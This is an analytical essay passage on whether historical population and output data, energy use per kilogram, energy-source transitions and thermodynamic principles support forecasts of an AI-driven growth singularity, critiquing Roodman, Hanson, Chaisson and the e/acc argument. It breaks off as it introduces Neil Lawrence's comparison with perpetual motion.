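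### Before 1800, output is mostly population again

Nobody measured economic output for most of history, so we can't check whether it independently followed the same curve as population, which would have been a second piece of evidence for smooth acceleration.

Roodman assumes that people lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and multiplies this by population to estimate economic output. From 1 CE he uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, filling the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. World income per person therefore falls between 1300 and 1400 in his data, though historians think that European survivors of the Black Death became richer.

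Brad De Long, another economist, made a longer series in 1998 by assuming that people were richer when population was growing faster. He estimated the strength of that relationship from data for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By his method, income rose from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly.

The population figures aren't independent either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces both Kremer's and Maddison's early figures largely to a single atlas, published by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones in 1978. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates. Roodman takes his error margins from a database that gives ±25% for population in 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

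The population and output records agree for most of history largely because one was built from the other. They diverge only in the last two centuries, when output per person rose and then population growth slowed.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. In his account the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a long time, until a much faster kind of growth that began in a small sector comes to dominate the rest. He fitted this to De Long's output series, with different figures for prehistory. His preferred version has three economic modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier one:

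| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives doubling times of about 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

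Hanson calls the pattern "remarkably precise", but three ratios that happen to be similar are weak grounds for predicting a fourth. He concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output, and excluding brain size leaves only two speed-ups. One of those was incomplete. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which in the model is the underlying doubling time of a slow transition that was only halfway through in 2020.

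Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time is sensitive to the choice of model. A sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that fit, the industrial mode doubles every 15 years, and an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years comes between farming and industry. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. When Hanson refitted both models to data ending in 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

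Economic growth after 2000 was also slower than Roodman's preferred fit implies. With the parameters in the table, output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but he reports that it only doubled.

The foraging mode rests on two estimates of the population before 10,000 BC. Roodman found that one of them, half a million people, appears to contain an arithmetical error, since the stated area and density give 9.65 million. The other comes from genetic evidence about living people's ancestors, who may have been only a fraction of the humans alive at the time. The doubling time may still be roughly right, as Deevey's older figures give about 206,000 years. But there are too few estimates to show that growth was steady between them.

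Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. His exponential models seem to fit clearly better, but they have eight adjustable numbers each, while a hyperbola has only two or three. By December 2000, Hanson's abstract said that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

### Adding chance to the curve

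Roodman wanted to know whether history's jumps could be random deviations from one accelerating trend. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is roughly

s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

where s reflects reinvestment and δ covers depreciation and other outside influences. A shock such as a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which then changes its later growth. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

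Roodman's model, fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, gives B = 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the reinvestment term by 46%. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In the model, output starting from its 2019 level has around a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never becoming infinite, and the median date at which it does so is 2047. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result to mean that the economy may be less stable than recent growth suggests. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a further boom and exhausted resources one possible cause of collapse.

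The dates depend heavily on the data:

| Output data used | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

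Nineteen more years of data moved the predicted date of the singularity sixteen years later. Roodman's own checks show why. Output was higher than the model predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but it has fallen further and further behind the predictions since 1960, and random shocks should not push output in the same direction for sixty years.

The two records also give different results when he fits them individually. The fit to population alone gives a median date of 2175 for reaching infinity, which reflects the fall in fertility. The fit to output per person is so poor that half of the simulated histories reach infinity by 6600 BCE. Output per person stayed nearly flat for too long and then rose too suddenly for a smooth curve of this kind.

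### Garfinkel's objection to the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the best-known critique of the smooth curve, Garfinkel agrees that growth accelerated around the industrial revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE trace back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

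Garfinkel also objects to how people interpret the fit. If a population didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would find B above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. So he started the data in 10,000 BCE and added later observations one at a time. B did not become reliably greater than zero until about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made it positive earlier, but mainly because of one observation, the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

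He also looked at regional population estimates from archaeological remains, such as dated charcoal and bones. Most showed a large burst of growth, which archaeologists often link to intensive farming, and in many regions the population then stayed level or declined. This looks more like a series of separate transitions than steady acceleration, though he does not think the transitions must have been clean exponentials. He instead favors the view that growth before industry was messy, with a rough upper limit.

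In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the population in 1 CE is too uncertain to support any conclusion about growth before and after it. But he argues that unreliable data count against both theories equally, so we should favor whichever theory was more plausible before we considered the data. He prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than three exponentials and better fits the period since 1500, where the data are best. He also distrusts the archaeological estimates, since people leave different remains when their way of life changes.

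Roodman replies to Garfinkel that rejecting B = 1 does not mean rejecting acceleration, because any B above zero, including his own estimate, leads to a singularity if nothing interferes. He also complains that the critics don't specify how far the data may deviate from their curves, and without such a limit, any curve fits. But he concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over. He adds that Hanson's series of growth modes also leads to a singularity if new modes keep coming, because each would last a fraction as long as the previous one.

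I think Garfinkel's main criticism holds. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) illustrates the problem by dividing population history into three hyperbolas, with breaks between 500 BC and AD 500 and between 1200 and 1400. Others defend a single hyperbola or three exponentials, and the ancient figures are too poor to show which is right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which uses the accelerating account in a wider argument about this century, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

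### Two more direct tests

The modern economy might provide better evidence because its data are much more reliable. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) builds a growth model in which progress in computing could make the whole economy accelerate. Whether it does depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs.

Suppose that computing grows by 20% a year and all other inputs by 2%, and that computing earns 5% of income. Output then grows by about 2.9% a year. If computing replaces other inputs easily, its share of income rises as it gets cheaper. If that share reached one half, output would grow by 11% a year. If computing doesn't replace other inputs easily, spending shifts to whatever is still scarce, computing's share falls, and growth falls back towards 2%.

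Nordhaus ran several tests of whether the economy was approaching such a singularity and concluded that one was not near. The tests predate ChatGPT, and economy-wide figures may give little warning anyway. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

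AI Impacts, a research group, used estimates of past world output to test for abrupt acceleration. Christiano had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The group asked whether past growth had always met a more general version of this condition, in which output completes a doubling in 4n years or less before it doubles in n years.

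Smooth curves pass this test easily, and only a sharp jump fails it. If the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. This ratio is 2 for Kremer's curve and 1.46 for Roodman's reinvestment term, and it exceeds four only if B is above 2. Steady exponential growth also passes, so passing doesn't show which of these is right.

In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled in about 1,200 years starting around 4900 BC, whereas the previous doubling had taken roughly 130,000 years. If that fit is correct, farming is at least one precedent for a growth transition without a doubling of intermediate length as a warning. The precedent is shaky because the prehistoric figures are poor.

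### What the last two centuries favour

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question whether even steady exponential growth is the right baseline. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and find strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In terms of the earlier equations, B would be −1. Economists' forecasts also match this pattern better than the exponential one.

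Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern also has steps, but they differ from Hanson's, and growth slows in percentage terms between them. Total output can still grow exponentially if labour and capital expand quickly enough, so the finding does not directly contradict the output record.

Of the three trajectories, population looks most like a burst that levels off. Output looks most like a step up to a faster, roughly steady growth rate, and the industrial revolution is the only such step clearly visible in the data. Continued acceleration fits worst. Even Christiano, who favours it, considers the recent slowdown unlikely under continued acceleration and typical under constant exponential growth. The slowdown is therefore evidence for steady exponential growth over continued acceleration, though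 nobody in this debate has reliably estimated how strong that evidence is.

Sixty years may be too short a period to support strong conclusions. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Another burst is possible, but the historical record is too limited to predict its timing or size. It contains only two economy-wide transitions, and the data for one of them are mostly guesses.

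## Did earlier transitions share a rise in energy use, and does AI?

Energy use offers a way to compare transitions that have little else in common, because bacteria, farms and factories all need energy. Estimates of ancient output, by contrast, are mostly guesses about population. Some researchers argue that each transition raised the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of matter, while others argue that each one opened up a new source of energy.

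### Power per kilogram

Eric Chaisson's energy rate density is a system's power divided by its mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its value is 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 65-kilogram adult uses about 130 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram, which is about ten thousand times the Sun's value.

Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, collects values of power per kilogram for systems from galaxies to fighter jets. The human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.35 kilograms, or about 15 watts per kilogram. For society, he divides the 19 terawatts that humanity uses by the combined body mass of the 7.3 billion people then alive.

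| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Reptiles | 0.3 |
| Most efficient plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Mammals (typical) | 4 |
| Birds in flight | 9 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Human society | 50 |
| American car (2004) | 91 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |
| Newest fighter jets | 8,200 |

Systems that appeared later in the history of the universe tend to have a higher energy flow per unit of mass. Chaisson suggests that energy flow helps to cause this trend, because systems survive when they use energy within an optimal range and disappear when they get too little or too much. He finds no sign in his data of the maximum or minimum entropy principles that other researchers have proposed.

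The values for human societies also show acceleration. The doubling times below follow from Chaisson's figures and approximate dates.

| Society | Years ago | Watts per kilogram | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 4 | |
| Early farmers | 10,000 | 10 | 220,000 years |
| Early industrialists | 200 | 30 | 6,200 years |
| United States today | 0 | 200 | 73 years |

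The last row exaggerates the speed-up, since it compares early industrialists with one of the world's heaviest users of energy. With the world average of 50 watts per kilogram instead, the last doubling time is about 270 years, which is still much shorter than in farming times. The size of the jump depends heavily on which present-day figure is used.

Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, plots societies and machines together and concludes that their combined growth is faster than exponential, but he sees no evidence of a uniquely important singularity. He expects smart machines to challenge humanity's dominance, but regards this as one more milestone, like the origin of life or of language. He also thinks the values for engines and aircraft may already be levelling off.

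His chart, like Kurzweil's, has two logarithmic axes and counts time back from the present, so its upward trend can't show that anything special is about to happen.

### Where the trend breaks down

Chaisson warns that his claims about evolution are "broad and general, not specific and detailed along individual lineages". He finds no strong correlation between energy rate density and evolution for individual animal species. For example, reptiles appeared after fish and amphibians but have a slightly lower energy rate density (0.3 watts per kilogram, compared with 0.4).

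Much of the variation in power per kilogram among animals has little to do with complexity. Small animals use more per kilogram than large ones, so a mouse has a higher value than a human. Among birds, body mass accounts for more than 90% of the variation. Aquatic mammals have values two to three times higher than those of land mammals of similar size, partly because water carries heat away faster than air. Desert mammals have unusually low values because food is scarce.

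The values also change with what an animal is doing. By Chaisson's figures, a person uses about 3 watts per kilogram while fishing, 8 while cutting down a tree and 20 while riding a bicycle. He replies that harder tasks are more complex. This may be true of cycling compared with fishing, but a person sprinting in a straight line also uses far more power than one sitting still and proving a theorem.

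The brain is the most relevant case for an intelligence explosion, and its power use per kilogram hardly differs between species. A mouse's brain uses about 10 watts per kilogram and a human's about 15. Chaisson gives about 20 for primate brains in general, although he also says that the human brain has a higher value than any other living primate's. Humans stand out more clearly in the share of the body's energy that goes to the brain, which is 20–25% in humans and 7–12% in great apes. A large gain in intelligence therefore came with little or no rise in power per kilogram of brain.

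### Are jet engines more complex than brains?

Some historians who study the whole span of time since the Big Bang, notably Fred Spier, object to the high values for machines. They distinguish complexity that arises naturally from the complexity of things people build. Without this distinction, a car scores six times as high as its driver's brain, and a fighter jet scores more than five hundred times as high as its pilot's.

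Chaisson accepts this ranking. He argues that people are part of nature, so their inventions belong on the same scale as stars and animals. Cultural evolution builds on biological evolution, and he sees no reason why its products should be simpler than their makers. Machines also do things that bodies can't, such as flying at high speed. He says the measure is of complexity, not intelligence, and he is willing to apply it to vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers.

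Chaisson's reply addresses the distinction between natural and artificial things, but not the suspicion that his measure tracks something other than complexity. A 3-kilowatt electric kettle that weighs 2.5 kilograms when full uses 1,200 watts per kilogram, eighty times as much as the brain, yet it consists of little more than a heating element and a switch. Chaisson defines complexity in terms of the intricacy and variety among a system's interacting parts, so the kettle should rank far below the brain.

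Another problem is that Chaisson counts the energy used by society's cars, buildings and factories but divides it by the mass of human bodies alone. He defends this by analogy with an ant colony, whose essence is the ants rather than the soil around them. But most of the energy in his total never passes through a human body. If each person's share of society included just ten tonnes of buildings, roads and vehicles, his figure would fall from 50 to about 0.26 watts per kilogram, slightly below a reptile's.

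Chaisson's data show a general rise from stars to animals to industrial societies, but the measure is too sensitive to heat, size and the choice of boundaries to show whether a particular system is the next step. A new machine could have a high value just because it is powerful.

### New sources of energy

*Revolutions in energy input and material cycling in Earth history* (Lenton, Pichler and Weisz, 2016) avoids the problem of mass by counting the total energy that living things or human societies capture. It identifies six revolutions, three in the history of life and three in human history. The figures below are in exajoules (10¹⁸ joules) a year. Those for photosynthesis give the energy that organisms store in new growth.

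| Revolution | Approximate start | Energy captured once established (exajoules a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis without oxygen | 3.7 billion years ago | up to about 225, by all life |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 billion years ago | about 450, by all life |
| Land plants | 470 million years ago | about 3,900, by all life |
| Controlled fire | 1.5 million to 790,000 years ago | 0.014–0.06, by humans |
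| Farming | 10,000 BP | about 20 in 1500 CE, by humans |
| Industry | 1850 CE | about 600 today, by humans |

The step from the first kind of photosynthesis to the second shows how switching to a more abundant resource can remove a limit on growth. Photosynthesis needs electrons, and the earliest forms probably took them from hydrogen or dissolved iron, which were scarce. Later organisms got electrons by splitting water, which takes more energy but is possible almost anywhere on Earth's surface. Nutrients such as phosphorus then became the main limit. Plants relaxed that limit when they colonised the land and drew nutrients from rock with the help of fungi.

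Fire raised human energy use to between two and four times what the body needs. Farming raised it again, from 7–15 gigajoules per person a year to 45–75. The industrial revolution made fossil fuels the main source, and human energy use has grown about tenfold since 1850. Population growth accounts for much of that growth, so energy use per person has not quite doubled.

The gaps between these revolutions don't shrink steadily. About a billion years separate the first two, but more than two billion separate the second from the third. The human revolutions are closer together, partly because Lenton and colleagues switch from measuring all life to measuring one species. Fire, for example, was a great change for early humans, but the energy it added was only about a thousandth of a percent of what plants and other photosynthesisers capture today.

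Using more energy also didn't always benefit people immediately. Lenton and colleagues report that early farmers worked longer hours than foragers, had less varied diets and got fewer calories per hour of work. But once the population had grown through farming, people couldn't return to foraging without a large fall in numbers. Between 1500 and 1850, total energy use tripled from about 20 to 60 exajoules, while energy use per person barely changed.

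Olivia Judson's *The energy expansions of evolution* (2017) instead divides the history of life and Earth by energy source. The sources, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, are geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. None has disappeared, so each new source has added to the range available to life. According to Freie Universität Berlin, Judson argues that each source allowed life to become more diverse and complex and changed the planet in ways that shaped later evolution.

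Like Lenton and colleagues, Judson lists sunlight and fire, but she also counts oxygen and flesh as separate sources. Oxygen lets organisms get more energy from the same food, and animals that eat other animals use energy that plants have already captured, so neither brings more sunlight into the living world. Judson's list leaves out farming and industry, although burning fossil fuels could count as an extension of fire. The number of energy transitions, five or six, therefore depends on whether a transition requires new energy or just a new way to use it.

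Robert Aunger (2007) proposes a sequence in which an energy innovation leads to new structure and then to new forms of control. In the industrial revolution, for instance, coal-fired steam engines came before large factories and railway networks, which then needed new kinds of management. This is a stricter test than a general rise in energy use because the energy innovation must come first. AI fits the sequence awkwardly because AI systems provide a new form of control, but no new source of energy preceded them.

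### Complex cells as a test case

The origin of complex cells is a chance to check whether more energy caused a transition. All animals, plants and fungi are made of these cells, called eukaryotic cells, which are usually much larger than bacteria and keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. Most also contain mitochondria, small structures that release energy from food and are descended from free-living bacteria.

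Lenton and colleagues connect complex cells with the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. Breaking down a mole of sugar with oxygen releases about 2,870 kilojoules, about twelve times the 232 released by fermenting it to alcohol. Following Nick Lane and William Martin (2010), they say that mitochondria then allowed cells to support much larger genomes and, eventually, bodies with many types of cell.

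But oxygen can't be the whole explanation. Lane (2018) points out that many bacteria and archaea, another group of simple cells, can also use oxygen. They should have gained the same benefits, yet none developed into large, complex organisms. He looks for the constraint in the cell's structure instead, particularly in whether it has mitochondria.

Part of the argument is that respiring bacteria generate most of their energy at the membrane around the cell, which grows more slowly than the cell's volume. If a round bacterium doubles in diameter, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so it has half as much membrane per unit of volume. A cell with mitochondria can add membrane inside as it grows.

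Lane and Martin concluded that mitochondria greatly increased the energy available per gene, which is different from Chaisson's measure, energy rate density (power per kilogram). If a complex cell has 10,000 times the mass of a bacterium and the same power per kilogram, but only four times as many genes, it has 2,500 times as much power per gene. If Lane and Martin are right, Chaisson's measure could miss the energy gain behind one of the most important transitions in the history of life.

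Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov dispute the conclusion. They argue that a gene's energy use should be judged as a share of the cell's whole energy budget, and that this share falls as cells get larger, in bacteria as well as in eukaryotes. If a gene in the example above used 1,000 times as much energy in the larger cell, because the cell needs many more copies of each protein, its share of the budget would still be ten times smaller than in the bacterium. On this view, large cells can support more genes because they are large, and mitochondria were not a prerequisite.

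The two sides can agree that complex cells have more power per gene and still disagree about what caused the transition. Lane's position is stronger if bacteria could not have grown large without mitochondria, while Lynch and Marinov's is stronger if size alone explains the difference. The timing doesn't settle this. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably lived 1.8 to 1.7 billion years ago, at least 500 million years after oxygen began to accumulate, and the first evidence of bodies with several cell types is later still. Energy may have made complex life possible without making it likely at any particular time.

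### AI on Chaisson's scale

Chaisson's scale includes computers that predate modern AI. He calculated about 6 watts per kilogram for ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, and 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. A desktop computer from 1990 scored 20, and a later MacBook scored 28. Titan, the world's most powerful supercomputer when he made the calculation, reached about 50.

AI hardware has continued this rise. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight AI accelerators (chips designed for the calculations that AI needs), draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts and weighs about 142 kilograms. That is about 100 watts per kilogram, nearly seven times as much as the human brain and about the same as a car. A single accelerator card draws more power per kilogram because its weight doesn't include the server's case, fans and power supplies. Nvidia's older H100 card, for example, draws up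 to 350 watts and weighs about 1.2 kilograms, which works out to roughly 290 watts per kilogram.

The choice of boundary can again reverse the ranking. Suppose a data centre's building and cooling equipment weigh ten times as much as its servers and add 30% to the servers' power use. Power use per kilogram then falls from 100 watts for the servers alone to about 12 watts for the whole site, which is below the brain's value.

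More importantly, power per kilogram is a poor measure of what a computer can do. Chaisson compares an iPhone 4 with a Cray supercomputer from decades earlier. Both used similar power per kilogram, but the phone was about 100 times faster and 20,000 times cheaper. Power per kilogram rose about sixteenfold in the eighty years from ENIAC to the DGX B200, doubling roughly every twenty years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every eighteen months for decades. Most of the improvement in computing came from doing more with each joule, which power per kilogram doesn't measure.

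AI is thus consistent with Chaisson's trend, but so were cars and jet engines, neither of which started an intelligence explosion.

### Is AI's energy use a transition yet?

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. AI accounted for only part of this, since the estimate also covers web services, video, storage and other computing.

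Averaged over the year, 415 terawatt-hours is about 47 gigawatts. Humanity's total energy use in Chaisson's figures is 19 terawatts, so data centres account for about 0.25% of it. Power stations that burn fuel lose much of its energy as heat, but the share would stay below 1% even if each unit of electricity took three units of fuel energy to produce. Data centres used about 6 watts per person, less than a typical LED light bulb.

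By the standards of Lenton and colleagues, AI has not yet raised energy use enough to count as a transition. Fire at least doubled the energy each person used, farming raised it about fivefold, and industry has raised humanity's total tenfold. All the world's data centres have added less than 1% to that total. AI use has grown since 2024, but even if data centres used ten times as much energy as they did that year, they would account for only about 2.5% of humanity's energy use.

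AI also fails Judson's test as it stands, because data centres run on electricity from fuel, sunlight, wind, water and nuclear power, all of which people already used. Like AI, the first animals that ate other animals used energy that others had captured, but flesh was a concentrated food that earlier organisms had not exploited in this way. Electricity had already powered other machines for more than a century before modern AI.

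The small numbers are weak evidence about what comes next. Early fire use would have been too small to notice in the planet's energy budget, and cities became widespread only about 5,000 years after farming began. The rise of oxygen also shows that a major transition can give organisms more energy without their capturing more sunlight. AI could likewise have large effects by using existing energy better, although it would then not fit well with the claim that every transition brings a new energy source.

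AI would need about 19 terawatts to double humanity's energy use, some 400 times what all data centres used in 2024. To reach that level, data centre energy use would have to double every year for almost nine years, or every three years for about twenty-six. That growth would need power stations and chip factories as well as better software, so it depends on how quickly AI can speed up physical production.

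## Can thermodynamics predict an intelligence explosion or tell it from its rivals?

Data centres use so little of humanity's energy that measuring energy use cannot yet show whether AI is a growth transition. Physical laws might be more informative if they determined which way a system must develop, or how fast. Several writers think they do, based on four principles: the second law of thermodynamics, maximum entropy production, maximum power and dissipative adaptation. Only the second law has firm support, and it does not determine how fast a system develops.

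### Direction and rate

The second law of thermodynamics is as secure as anything in physics. It says that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, which fixes the direction of change but not the rate. A log in a shed would raise total entropy by reacting with the oxygen around it, but the second law allows it to lie there for fifty years or burn in an hour. Which happens depends on whether something heats the log enough to start the reaction. Chemists study the speed of reactions separately, in the field of kinetics.

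The principle of maximum entropy production is an attempt to supply the missing rate. A system with energy flowing steadily through it, such as the atmosphere, may have several possible steady states. According to the principle, it will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest within the limits its surroundings impose. Niven (2009), in *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System*, credits the principle with more than three decades of successful predictions about systems with flows of mass, energy or electric charge. If the principle held generally, it would determine how fast a steady state produces entropy, but not how quickly a system changes from one state to another. An intelligence explosion would be a change of that kind.

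The evidence that the principle of maximum entropy production holds generally is weak. *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) finds some experimental support for a version that counts only part of the entropy a system produces, but warns that it may fail in most interesting cases, such as turbulent flow. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) gives a mathematical counterexample. Many researchers had relied on a derivation by Roderick Dewar, but *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that its foundations are faulty, and mentions a claim that the right assumption would lead to minimum entropy production instead. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reviews the counterexamples and concludes that the ordinary equations for the movement of heat and matter determine which steady states are stable,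 with no need for a separate rule about entropy.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that any principle of maximum entropy production must specify whether it means the entropy produced by the structure, by its energy source or by both together. Suppose a 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm powers a set of 3-ohm heating wires connected in parallel.

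| Number of wires | Heat from the wires (watts) | Heat inside the battery (watts) | Total (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| 12 | 23 | 92 | 115 |
| Very many | almost 0 | almost 144 | almost 144 |

At a fixed temperature, entropy production is proportional to heat. The wires alone produce the most entropy when there are three, but the whole circuit produces more with each added wire. In the model in *Competition for Survival*, a structure keeps adding elements after its own entropy production has peaked, until the whole circuit's reaches its maximum.

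The same circuit illustrates the maximum power principle, which Alfred Lotka, a mathematician who studied populations, proposed in 1922. Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy and use it to survive and reproduce, so the total flow of energy through living things tends to grow. If motors replaced the wires, the battery would deliver the most useful power to three of them, although half its energy would be wasted. A single motor would use the energy more efficiently but deliver less useful power. Lotka added that the total flow grows only while unused matter and energy remain. When they run short, organisms that use energy efficiently may outcompete those that use it quickly. While supplies last, the principle implies that energy flow will grow, but not how fast. It is a hypothesis about competition between organisms, so evidence for it has to come from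 ecology, not thermodynamics.

### England's dissipative adaptation

The newest of the four principles, from the physicist Jeremy England and his colleagues, is the one writers on AI cite most. It builds on Gavin Crooks's 1999 result that the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run in reverse. Physicists measure this heat in units of kT, roughly the energy of a single particle's random motion. A process that gives off 10 units is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse.

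Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use this relation to compare two possible futures of a system that an outside force keeps supplying with energy. Four things determine which future is more likely:

- how many microscopic arrangements belong to each future, since more arrangements make it more likely;
- how easily the system can get there in the time available, which depends on the barriers in the way;
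- how much heat the system gives off on average along the way, with more heat making a future more likely;
- how much that heat varies from one path to another, with less variation making a future more likely.

The last two items imply a tendency called dissipative adaptation, in which driven matter may drift into arrangements that reliably absorb energy and release it as heat. Such arrangements can look designed for their surroundings. But the tendency holds only if the two futures being compared are otherwise equal. A future that gives off 10 units more heat than another is 22,000 times more likely if all else is equal, but about seven times less likely if the barriers in its way count against it by 12 units. The published version of the paper replaces the number of arrangements with closeness to thermal equilibrium, so a state far from equilibrium, such as a living one, starts at a disadvantage.

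The relation alone therefore determines neither a direction nor a rate. Perunov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it is useful at all. First, applying it in full requires knowing the rates of all the transitions the system could make, and anyone who knew those could simply simulate the system. Second, extremely rare paths dominate one of the averages in the equation. They reduce both problems by considering only the likely paths, and present the result as a general tendency instead of a method of prediction. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

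England's work also includes a formula for the maximum rate at which anything that copies itself can grow, described in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019). The maximum rises with the heat that each copy gives off, and falls if the copies are more durable or more highly organised. Each additional 0.69 units of heat doubles it. The formula doesn't predict actual growth, because a replicator can give off a lot of heat and still grow slowly.

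### The accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to develop as fast as possible. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), two of its founders, who write under pseudonyms, base it on England's physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
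2. Things that copy themselves do this faster, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence helps living things to find patterns that lead to more resources, so the tendency favours intelligence too.
4. Companies and states compete for resources in the same way, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence.
5. The universe therefore has a "thermodynamic bias" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and people should help to speed up the process.

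The argument departs from the physics at step 1, which keeps only the part of England's relation about heat. Step 3 then needs the premise that a smarter arrangement of matter gives off more heat than the alternatives open to it, and no law of physics implies this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay whose author accepts England's derivation, shows how often this premise fails.

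Suppose a tree and its soil are inside a barrier that only radiation can cross. The leaves turn part of the sunlight into sugar, which the tree later burns, giving off heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would heat the soil directly. Entropy production is about the same in both cases, so it gives the tree no advantage. Other parts of the relation favour bare soil, since a seed can rot much more easily than it can grow into a tree.

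The amount of sunlight a planet turns into heat also doesn't determine whether it develops life. Earth would turn sunlight into heat and radiate it into space even if nothing lived there. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. Whether life develops depends on a planet's chemistry and temperature, which an investigator would have to study in detail with or without England's equation.

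Another objection in the essay is that the relation applies only to systems with an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. If producing entropy were what mattered, intelligence would also be a poor way to do it. Bacteria burning a kilogram of sugar at room temperature raise entropy by about 54,000 joules per kelvin, while dropping the same kilogram into a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun raises it by about 10²⁵ joules per kelvin.

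Step 5 also adds a value judgement. Even if physics favoured some outcome, that would not make the outcome good. The essay notes that people falling out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If the bias towards smarter civilisations were as hard to resist as gravity, it would not need a movement to help it along.

An accelerationist could make the more modest claim that where unused energy is available, organisms and companies that can exploit it will tend to spread. That is plausible, but it restates Lotka's principle, including the condition that unused energy is available, and it doesn't single out intelligence. Plants and other photosynthesisers still capture more than six times as much energy as humanity uses.

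### Lawrence's comparison with perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning at Cambridge, draws the opposite conclusion from related physics. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he imagines the carmakers of 1925 promising cars that need no fuel, and finds the promise of superintelligence just as silly. A footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity". *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, a talk he gave in March 2026, contains the full argument:

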